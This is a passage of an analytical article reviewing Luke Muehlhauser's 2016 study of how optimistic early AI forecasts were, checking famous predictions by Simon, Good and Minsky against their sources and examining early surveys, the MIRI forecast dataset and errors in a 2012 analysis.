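# Luke Muehlhauser's review of past AI forecasts: how optimistic were the early predictions?

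## What the review asked, how it was done and what it found

Researchers have been forecasting human-level artificial intelligence since about the time the field began, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. According to the usual account, AI researchers have promised ever since that machines would be as capable as people within about twenty years, and they have always been wrong. People who repeat this account often conclude that planners should discount today's forecasts, because the same sort of people are making the same sort of guess.

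Some data, as well as anecdote, supports the story. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala, researchers at two institutes concerned with the long-term future of AI, analysed 95 dated predictions of its arrival. Experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, later published a note on an error in the paper. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the same analysis to support its remark that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record", but concludes only that we should be cautious about placing much weight on any one future trajectory. That is a reason for wider error bars in both directions. It would justify later dates only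 if forecasts had consistently been too early and continued to be.

Luke Muehlhauser examined how optimistic early AI forecasts were in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He published it on 1 May 2016 and updated it that September. He had joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and worked there as a research analyst. Before that, he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, according to his staff biography (Coefficient Giving, *Luke Muehlhauser*). Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

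The answer mattered to a decision the organisation was making. Five days after the review came out, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called this a larger "bet" than those on its other focus areas, though not necessarily larger in money. Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He wrote that the cause would probably have been a focus area without that forecast, but that the forecast was important to ranking it so high. He had also met people who told him to discount current researchers' views heavily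 because of past "false alarms".

Muehlhauser and his employer were both already inclined to take advanced AI seriously, and a finding against heavily discounting current AI forecasts suited the programme. But he printed his evidence in long quotations that anyone can check, and some of his conclusions are awkward for his own side. He admits, for example, that he might have fallen for the early optimism himself.

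### The timelines study and its definition of human-level AI

The review supplemented Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), which examined the evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, mostly expert surveys and extrapolations of computing power. He thought the best survey was Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. The median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, with wide disagreement around each date. The hardware extrapolations estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then project the year in which that much computing power will become affordable. Muehlhauser gave them very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the harder part.

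Muehlhauser's answer to the question in the title was "Very little." His 70% confidence interval for the time remaining ran from 10 to 120 years. In a footnote to the original version, Muehlhauser (2015) added that if he forgot the figure and was asked again, he might just as easily say 15 to 90 years, or 10 to 150.

The term the review uses throughout, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), also comes from this study. Müller and Bostrom use it for AI that equals or beats a typical person at most human professions. Muehlhauser suggested a stricter version, in which the machine must match the median-skilled paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. The high cost limit makes this a test of what machines can do, regardless of whether employing them would be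 worthwhile. He noted that someone interested in the job market might instead choose 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human cost.

Hardly any forecast, old or new, is that exact, so Muehlhauser writes in the review of "HLMI (or something like it)". Because this term is loose, whether an old remark counts as a forecast of HLMI is often a matter of judgement, and two careful readers could arrive at different counts. For example, Herbert Simon's line about machines doing any work a man can do looks like a clear case on its own, but the sentences after it make it less clear.

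The 2015 study had already touched on the received story. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had listed common complaints about AI forecasts, including that people always predict AI in twenty years' time, or just before their own deaths, and that researchers have always been very optimistic and always wrong. Grace did not find these compelling. Muehlhauser mostly agreed but thought a weaker version of the twenty-year complaint worth keeping. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will come may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path to the goal and anything later seems overconfident. Judging by eye from Grace's chart of forecasts, he thought the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. That is a real concession to the received story, but the habit he describes comes from ignorance more than enthusiasm, and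 such guesses may turn out too late as easily as too early.

In conversations, Muehlhauser occasionally seemed to change someone's mind about how much the past wrong forecasts mattered, but the person's overall timeline rarely changed. He suspected that people's timelines didn't really rest on such arguments, and said his own might not either.

### Method

For the review, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI. Those he quotes include books by Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier, H. P. Newquist and Nils Nilsson (himself an early AI scientist), as well as the historical chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. He drew on these histories for the broad outline of when optimism rose and fell and what the researchers were optimistic about.

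Muehlhauser traced many of the predictions to the original talk, report or article rather than relying on the histories, and read them in context. He often found that the primary and secondary sources differed. He also sorted the 65 individual forecasts in the MIRI dataset by who had made them. The dataset is a collection of public predictions begun by contractors working with his former institute.

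The last part of the method was a thought experiment in which Muehlhauser asked how he would have responded to the hype and its critics if he had been trying to forecast AI in the 1950s and 1960s with only the writings of the time. The answer bears on whether to discount current forecasts because the early ones were too optimistic. If a careful outsider in 1965 could have seen that the optimists were wrong, a careful outsider today can judge the current arguments on their merits and has less need to apply a blanket discount. If nobody could have seen it, the case for a blanket discount is stronger. He admits that hindsight weakens the exercise, because he can't read a critique from 1965 without knowing how the next fifty years went.

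### The five findings

He reported these as impressions, and most of them carry a "seems":

- The peak of AI hype was from 1956 to 1973. Even so, people commonly exaggerate the hype that some of the best-known predictions of the period imply.
- After about 1973 few experts discussed HLMI, or something similar, as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism.
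- The second major period of hype, in the early 1980s, was more about commercially useful "expert systems" than about HLMI. These are programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists to one narrow task.
- The collection of individual forecasts is not very diverse. About 70% of them come from the earliest AI scientists, from a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.
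- It is unclear whether the critics of the day would have persuaded Muehlhauser, or whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions. The most substantive early critique came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His guess is that he would have found it persuasive, but he can't be confident of that.

Muehlhauser accepts that the founders of AI were over-optimistic between 1956 and 1973. He writes of "widespread over-optimism in the early days of the field" and quotes several predictions that show it. His impression from the histories was that some of the earliest researchers thought HLMI might need only a couple of decades of work. He corrects the record on particular quotations that are less optimistic in context, or that a journalist may have invented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 survey of the forecasting literature, cites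 him for the broader claim that the degree of early hype in general "is commonly exaggerated" and that it was concentrated among a few prominent voices. Muehlhauser does say that the optimists failed to persuade most people, but the only clear doubter he could name among the AI scientists of the early years was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He found no other pessimistic forecasts from within the field in the time he had.

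The findings mostly undermine the claim that experts have always expected HLMI within a few decades. If they made such forecasts during the first seventeen years and then largely stopped, a single generation made the mistake, which is weaker evidence of a standing bias than seven decades of repeated failure would be. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reaches much the same view from an early survey, concluding that researchers "didn't just predict 'twenty years' every year since Dartmouth". It isn't a fully independent check, since the post credits Muehlhauser with suggesting the question. A sceptic could reply that if leading researchers expected HLMI soon in only one earlier period, that period is the only precedent for today's similar forecasts, and its forecasts were wrong.

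### What a review of this kind can establish

Muehlhauser called the work a "short study" and "necessarily incomplete and non-systematic". He did not have time to consult Margaret Boden's 2006 history, perhaps the most substantial of those he left out, and wondered whether its account would match his. He also said he could not easily summarise all the evidence behind his impressions, so he offered a collection of quotations and data instead. Readers can check each item, but they can't see how he got from them to a judgement such as "few experts".

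Tracing a prediction to its source can show that a quotation is wrong or that the next paragraph changes its meaning, and a single document may be enough to settle the matter. But quotations cannot show how common a belief was. Muehlhauser observes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how fast the field would approach human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and people who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected it. A dozen bold statements from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky are therefore compatible with either a field full of optimists or a mostly indifferent one. Histories help only a little, because their writers also choose the memorable lines. Finding out how common the optimism was requires a systematic survey, and the earliest one Muehlhauser knew of dates from 1972.

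This weakens some of his findings more than others. His claim that few experts discussed HLMI after 1973 challenges the usual account the most, but it needs a wide search to support it because it concerns what is missing from the record. He concentrated on the earliest years of AI and listed a more thorough study of the 1970s through the 2000s as work still to be done. He had also found several forecasts that were not in the MIRI dataset, and suspected that more reading would turn up many others.

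Muehlhauser said he would be curious to learn whether people who read similar sources formed the same impressions. Nobody seems to have published such a study in the ten years since. The closest comparable work predates his review. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases: the Dartmouth conference, Dreyfus's criticism, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems. Its aim was to judge the quality of each prediction, and only the first two cases date from the years of peak hype. Muehlhauser later studied long-range forecasting in general for Open Philanthropy. He warned that past forecasters usually had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and that it is hard to know how closely their exercises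 resemble the forecasts a grant-maker needs.

As one further check, Muehlhauser proposed asking the earliest AI scientists still living what they had expected at the time and what they thought their colleagues expected. This gets harder every year. Minsky, for example, died in 2016, the year the review appeared. His recollections had also posed a problem, because Muehlhauser could not tell whether Minsky, looking back in the 1990s, remembered his 1970 views correctly.

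## The famous early predictions, read in their original sources

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men to study how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a "significant advance" in "one or more of these problems" but gave no date for solving any of them. This was more modest than the common claim that the field's founders expected to solve artificial intelligence in a single summer at Dartmouth.

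The proposal's bolder part is its underlying conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence because people can describe each one precisely enough. This is a claim about what is possible, with no date attached. McCarthy and colleagues thought programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware, though they allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions.

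Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined the proposal in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), an online version of part of their study of famous predictions. They found no excessive optimism in the full text, but concluded that its predictions were "very wrong" because every task it listed proved much harder than the organisers had thought. That conclusion fits what the organisers hoped better than what they wrote. At a conference in 2006, John McCarthy said the workshop had not lived up to his expectations mainly because AI "is harder than we thought". He probably hoped for more than the proposal promised, but the proposal does not forecast HLMI.

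### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made much more definite predictions in 1957, in a talk that they wrote together and Simon delivered to an audience of operations researchers. They had already helped to write a program that found proofs of theorems in logic, and Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were still very few. He nevertheless predicted four developments within ten years:

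- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years late.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The date depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and AI systems have since proved much more important results.
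- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This has no clear date either. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon had heard from a competent judge that the result was interesting. David Cope's program, which imitated Bach and other composers, won serious but divided attention from critics in the 1990s.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. This never happened, although many psychologists came to describe the mind as an information processor.

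Simon judged his record more kindly. According to the economist Richard Langlois, he said in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four (Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). No computer had beaten the champion by then, but multiplying his original ten years by four gives 1997, the year one did. His claim that the psychology prediction had come true is harder to accept.

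None of the four ten-year predictions is a forecast of HLMI. The closest statement in the talk is that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser notes that this has no explicit timeline but thinks that, alongside the ten-year predictions, it sounds like a forecast of highly general AI within a few decades, which seems a fair reading.

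### Good and Minsky

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published the most explicit forecasts of the period, and Muehlhauser found four of them. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected such a machine to design a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

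In 1962 he gave a single date, 1978, and argued for it. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton instead of an ordinary baby would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

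By 1965 Good was more cautious about the date. He thought it "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would arrive before the end of the century. That is a much more demanding standard than HLMI. In 1970 he expected such a machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his central date in 1962. Good revised his forecasts and gave error ranges, which few others did, but even the latest date in his last range, 2004, was too early.

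Marvin Minsky made a much more definite prediction in 1967 than in 1961. In 1961 he said he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 and lived until 2016, so he was describing what might happen over fifty years or more. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Nothing in the surrounding text softens this prediction. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s.

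### Simon's "any work" and comparative advantage

One of the most quoted early forecasts is Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon 1960), a short book on computers and management. Writers often credit it to *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon 1965), and the later date moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

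Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage over machines in many jobs. Simon listed some kinds of problem solving, face-to-face services, and work in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

Comparative advantage, however, depends on how much better a machine is at one task than at another. It doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose that a person and a machine can each do two kinds of work, at these rates:

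| Output in one hour | Accounts checked | Complaints settled |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 1 |
| One machine | 1,000 | 10 |

A firm has one machine and ten people, and it receives ten complaints an hour. The machine is a hundred times faster than a person at checking accounts and ten times faster at settling complaints. If the machine settles the complaints, it has no time for anything else, and the people check 100 accounts an hour. If the people settle them, the machine checks 1,000. The firm does better to leave complaints to people, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

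This works only while machine time is scarce. The machine settles as many complaints in an hour as a person does in ten, so if the firm could rent a second machine for less per hour than it pays ten people, it would have no reason to employ people for complaints either. Simon's expectation about jobs therefore depends on costs and is compatible with machines that can do everything. He separated the two questions himself, beginning his sentence about what machines will be capable of with "Technologically" and the next, about the work left to people, with "Economically".

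Muehlhauser's 2015 definition of HLMI also counts against his doubt, since its generous cost limit makes it a test of capability alone. A machine that can do any work a person can do meets that definition, whether or not it replaces human workers. The passage makes Simon's forecast about employment milder than the famous line suggests, but it hardly changes his forecast about capability. Simon's other writing from the same year as the passage makes it hard to believe that he was using "any work" loosely.

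That writing is "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay Simon contributed to a volume on the future of management. Two later scholars judged it very differently. The historian Thomas Haigh uses it in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) to show that the early researchers "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" their methods. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well".

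Both quote the same bold predictions from Simon. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" we would have the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also thought it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities "within the next decade", though he believed that the eyes, hands and legs would take much longer. Langlois doesn't defend the ten-year forecast, remarking that this isn't what people remember the 1970s for, but he admires Simon's account of how people and machines would divide the work. In Simon's example, a computer is a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at employee grievances, so the executives handle the grievances.

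The two verdicts are compatible, since Haigh is judging what Simon expected machines to be able to do and Langlois is judging what he expected people to be doing. But Simon's forecast about people's jobs was right partly for the wrong reason. He expected people to keep flexible jobs even though machines would be able to do them, whereas for decades people kept many of those jobs because machines couldn't do them. Langlois would object that it makes economic sense to build narrow machines in any case. The essay's job forecasts were also less consistent than Langlois's praise suggests. Langlois says Simon expected people to move into design, management and personal service, but Haigh's Communications of the ACM column quotes Simon predicting more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout is an elephant driver) and fewer scientists and executives.

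### The *Life* article of 1970

The boldest prediction appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, in Brad Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Darrach, a journalist, had visited the Stanford Research Institute to write about Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. According to Darrach, Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that the other researchers he checked this with all agreed that such a machine would come, but many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common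 remark.

Muehlhauser collected the evidence against Darrach's article. Pamela McCorduck reports in her history of the field that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies", and that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Daniel Crevier also writes in his history that Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

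Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told McCorduck that the laboratory was switching computer systems throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". The charge is serious because Darrach opens with an eyewitness account of Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into rooms, and pushing a ramp up to a platform to dislodge a block. Raphael added that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

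Darrach made other errors that are easy to confirm, such as misspelling the robot's name throughout and calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks and laying planks across crevices. Crevier commented that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors.

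All this makes the quotation unsafe to use, but it doesn't prove that Minsky never said it. Raphael could speak for what happened in his own laboratory at Stanford, but Minsky worked at MIT. "Out of context" could also mean that Darrach exaggerated a real remark. The misspellings show carelessness, but they don't show that he invented an interview. As for Minsky's later account, *AI prediction case study 1* warns that people unconsciously edit their memories of failed forecasts, and advises relying only on what they wrote at the time. The letter of denial would be much better evidence, since Minsky wrote it before anyone could know that the prediction would fail. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

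Minsky said in the same interview that his view around 1970 had been "realism", and illustrated it with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that remark before 1981. The remark is also hard to reconcile with what Minsky published in 1967, when he was convinced that a generation would be enough. But going from a generation to as little as three years would have been a remarkable change of mind, which is a reason to doubt the *Life* version too. The researchers' "15 years" is no more reliable, because it depends on the same reporter.

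### More cautious statements by McCarthy and Licklider

The earliest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy's remark is a 1977 newspaper or magazine article, which gives slightly different numbers. McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 50 years, or 2027, though he surely didn't intend such a precise reading.

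McCarthy was already cautious three years before the quip. In a draft article for general readers from May 1974, he wrote that a program with human-level intelligence was not near. He thought it impossible to estimate how far off it was, because some conceptual breakthroughs almost certainly had to come first. He gave no range of years, but his reasoning was the same as in 1977. He may have been more optimistic in the 1960s. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called a "then-plausible" goal. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like Simon's and Minsky's.

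The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who would soon direct much of the US military's funding for computer research, was cautious in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He argued that for a fairly long time the main intellectual advances would come from people and computers working closely together. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. If the partnership took five years to develop, that left 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

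Licklider is a counterexample to the idea that everyone gave confident dates. The 1980 date wasn't his own, and it referred to something well short of HLMI. He did count himself among the enthusiasts for AI, though, and was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future.

### Which predictions stand

In this table, a prediction "stands" if the source supports its bold reputation, whether or not it came true.

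| Statement | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Significant advance on at least one problem in a summer | Weakens: no forecast of HLMI |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Four achievements by 1967 | Stands, but none of the four is HLMI |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | First 1972–1989, then 1978, by 2000, and 1994 ± 10 | Stands |
| Simon's book, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work by 1980 | Stands for capability, weakens for jobs |
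| Simon's essay, 1960 | The brain's problem solving by 1970, all functions in organisations well before 1985 | Stands |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people within a lifetime | Weakens: a possibility with a distant limit |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Stands |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 | Average human intelligence by 1973–1978 | Doubtful |

Muehlhauser's two main examples of early predictions that people exaggerate are Simon's "any work" and the *Life* quotation, but he makes a strong case only against the *Life* quotation. The predictions of HLMI that hold up all come from three people, Simon, Good and Minsky, and most put it 15 to 30 years away. The familiar "twenty years" is therefore a reasonable description of what these three expected at the time, but their predictions don't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

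## What surveys and collections of forecasts show

The 1972 survey gives some idea of how many researchers shared the optimism of Simon, Good and Minsky. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists in Britain and the United States, all working in or close to machine intelligence, how soon computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Of his respondents, 27% expected such systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Muehlhauser takes these figures from *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which presents the results more readably than Michie did.

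Nearly three quarters of them expected human-level AI to take longer than the twenty years in the usual account. Most were still too optimistic, since 59% expected it by 2022 and it had not arrived by then.

The median answer is uncertain because Michie offered only about five options, with nothing between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives it as 50 years. Ten later surveys, all since 2005, commonly have medians of 20 to 40 years, and only two have medians above Michie's. But someone who expected to wait 35 years may have chosen 50. If the true expectations of those who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, close to the modern range.

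Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident people were, so "within 20 years" could mean near certainty or a hunch. Muehlhauser quotes a figure of 67 respondents, while AI Impacts counts 63. The survey's date matters more, because by 1972 the field was sixteen years past Dartmouth and Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline had passed. The same people might have given much earlier dates in 1960.

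### RAND's Delphi study of 1964

Eight years before Michie, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, came close to asking the same question. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, which pools expert opinion without the social pressure of a committee. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study ran six panels, each with four rounds, on subjects from population to weapons. Of about 150 people invited, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of those were RAND staff or consultants.

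The automation panel forecast a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer counted a machine as understanding the tests if it could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In their list of the panel's forecasts, ordered by median date, this one falls between items dated 1979 and 2010. Their sketch of the world in 2000 includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and their sketch of 1984 does not, so the median probably fell between those years, but no such machine existed in 2000.

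A high IQ score is a much narrower achievement than HLMI, so Michie's survey remains the earliest on human-level AI. Gordon and Helmer did ask in their questionnaires when computers might become the most significant intelligence on Earth, but they left that item out of their final lists. The IQ forecast is still useful evidence that over-optimism about machine intelligence extended beyond Simon, Good and Minsky, though each panel returned only about 15 questionnaires a round. The study made errors in both directions. It forecast a world population of 8 billion in 2100, but the population had almost reached that figure when Bauman looked back at the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*

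### The MIRI dataset

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005, so for most of the field's history the evidence consists of individual forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts explains how it later cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also removed entries that weren't about general AI and some that came from a biased search, and added a few that the collectors had missed. One duplicate was Michie's survey, which appeared a second time under the names of Firschein and Coles.

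These changes left the median predicted date at 2030. Interpreting vague statements differently had a larger effect. Armstrong and Sotala had given every prediction a single "median" date, a method that could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" some 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, which moved the median to 2037.

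The median prediction in the whole dataset put AI 30 years away. Six of the predictions date from before 1980, and all six put it sooner than that. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each of these predictions would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the calculation assumes six independent predictions drawn at random from the opinions of the time. People found these quotations by hand, and bold predictions are easier to find because they become famous. The early forecasters weren't independent either. Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. With only six predictions, missing just one early prediction of more than 30 years would raise the probability to about 6%, the chance that at least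 six out of seven fall below the median.

AI Impacts argues that Michie's 63 respondents should count for more than six public statements. The survey is better evidence of opinion in 1972, but Muehlhauser dates five of the early forecasts in the dataset to before 1971, so researchers may have become more cautious by the time Michie asked them.

### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts found more direct evidence that people who volunteer predictions are unusually optimistic. It compared seven later sets of survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. The median survey forecast was later than the public ones in three cases (by 7, 11 and 23 years), two years earlier in one, and within their range in the other three. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at about a decade, but warns that the matching was rough.

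Even after a correction of that size, the famous early predictions would still be too optimistic. Adding ten years to Simon's deadline of 1980 only moves it to 1990. But the correction does mean that a collection of quotations probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

The kind of researcher matters at least as much. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for people working specifically on artificial general intelligence and 2051 for other AI researchers. The overall median could therefore shift because more people from one group made predictions, even if researchers' views stayed the same.

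Muehlhauser gives these counts for the groups behind the 65 forecasts:

- The earliest AI scientists made 5, all before 1971.
- The futurists of the 1990s made 18. Many of them met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where people discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity.
- Alexander Kruel's interviewees made 23. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.
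- Everyone else made 29, according to the review.

These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The 29 is probably a misprint for 19. That would bring the total to 65 and make the first three groups 71% of it, which matches Muehlhauser's "about 70%".

The collectors' connections may explain this pattern. MIRI created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an active member of Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suggests that collectors with ties to machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. The dataset includes only five forecasts from the field's first scientists, so it provides very little evidence about the years of peak hype, on which the received story most depends.

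### Errors in the 2012 analysis

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, concluded that nobody is an expert at predicting when AI will arrive. They based this on the similarity of expert predictions to non-expert predictions and to past failed ones, but neither similarity supports the conclusion.

The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) rests on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert, but did have one called "expert authority". This column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert judgement instead of, say, a model or an argument. It had 62 predictions marked and 33 unmarked, the same as the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

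As a result, an expert who gave reasons could be labelled a non-expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was labelled an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. The column was a poor guide to expertise, but it had some value, since Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels.

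When Armstrong sorted the edited data by the forecasters' actual fields, the groups' predictions differed. Of the people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism. The groups are small, and the difference doesn't show that the experts are right, but the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions no longer has support.

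The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem, which AI Impacts explains with a simple example. Suppose that forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 split evenly between predicting AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. Their predictions come due in these years:

| Prediction made in | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
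| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |

If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of the six were for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30, an average of 16.7 years, compared with 20 for all nine. Because short predictions come due first, the failed ones look more optimistic, even though forecasters behaved in exactly the same way throughout.

So when failed predictions look like the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, forecasters' habits have probably changed. In the example, the two distributions would match only if six of the nine new forecasters in 2010 said 10 years, three said 20 and none said 30, which would make them more optimistic than the earlier forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala had drawn the opposite conclusion, that recent predictions resembled the failed ones and were likely to be wrong in the same way.

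A better test is to compare old predictions directly with new ones. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, though most were made within twenty years of each other. This fits the complaint that AI is always predicted to be the same distance away, and AI Impacts counts it as some evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events. But a sensible forecaster can also keep giving the same answer. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will say every year that it has a better than even chance of arriving within about 23 years. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take, which counts against the complaint that people predict AI just before their own deaths.

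### Forecasts too vague to score

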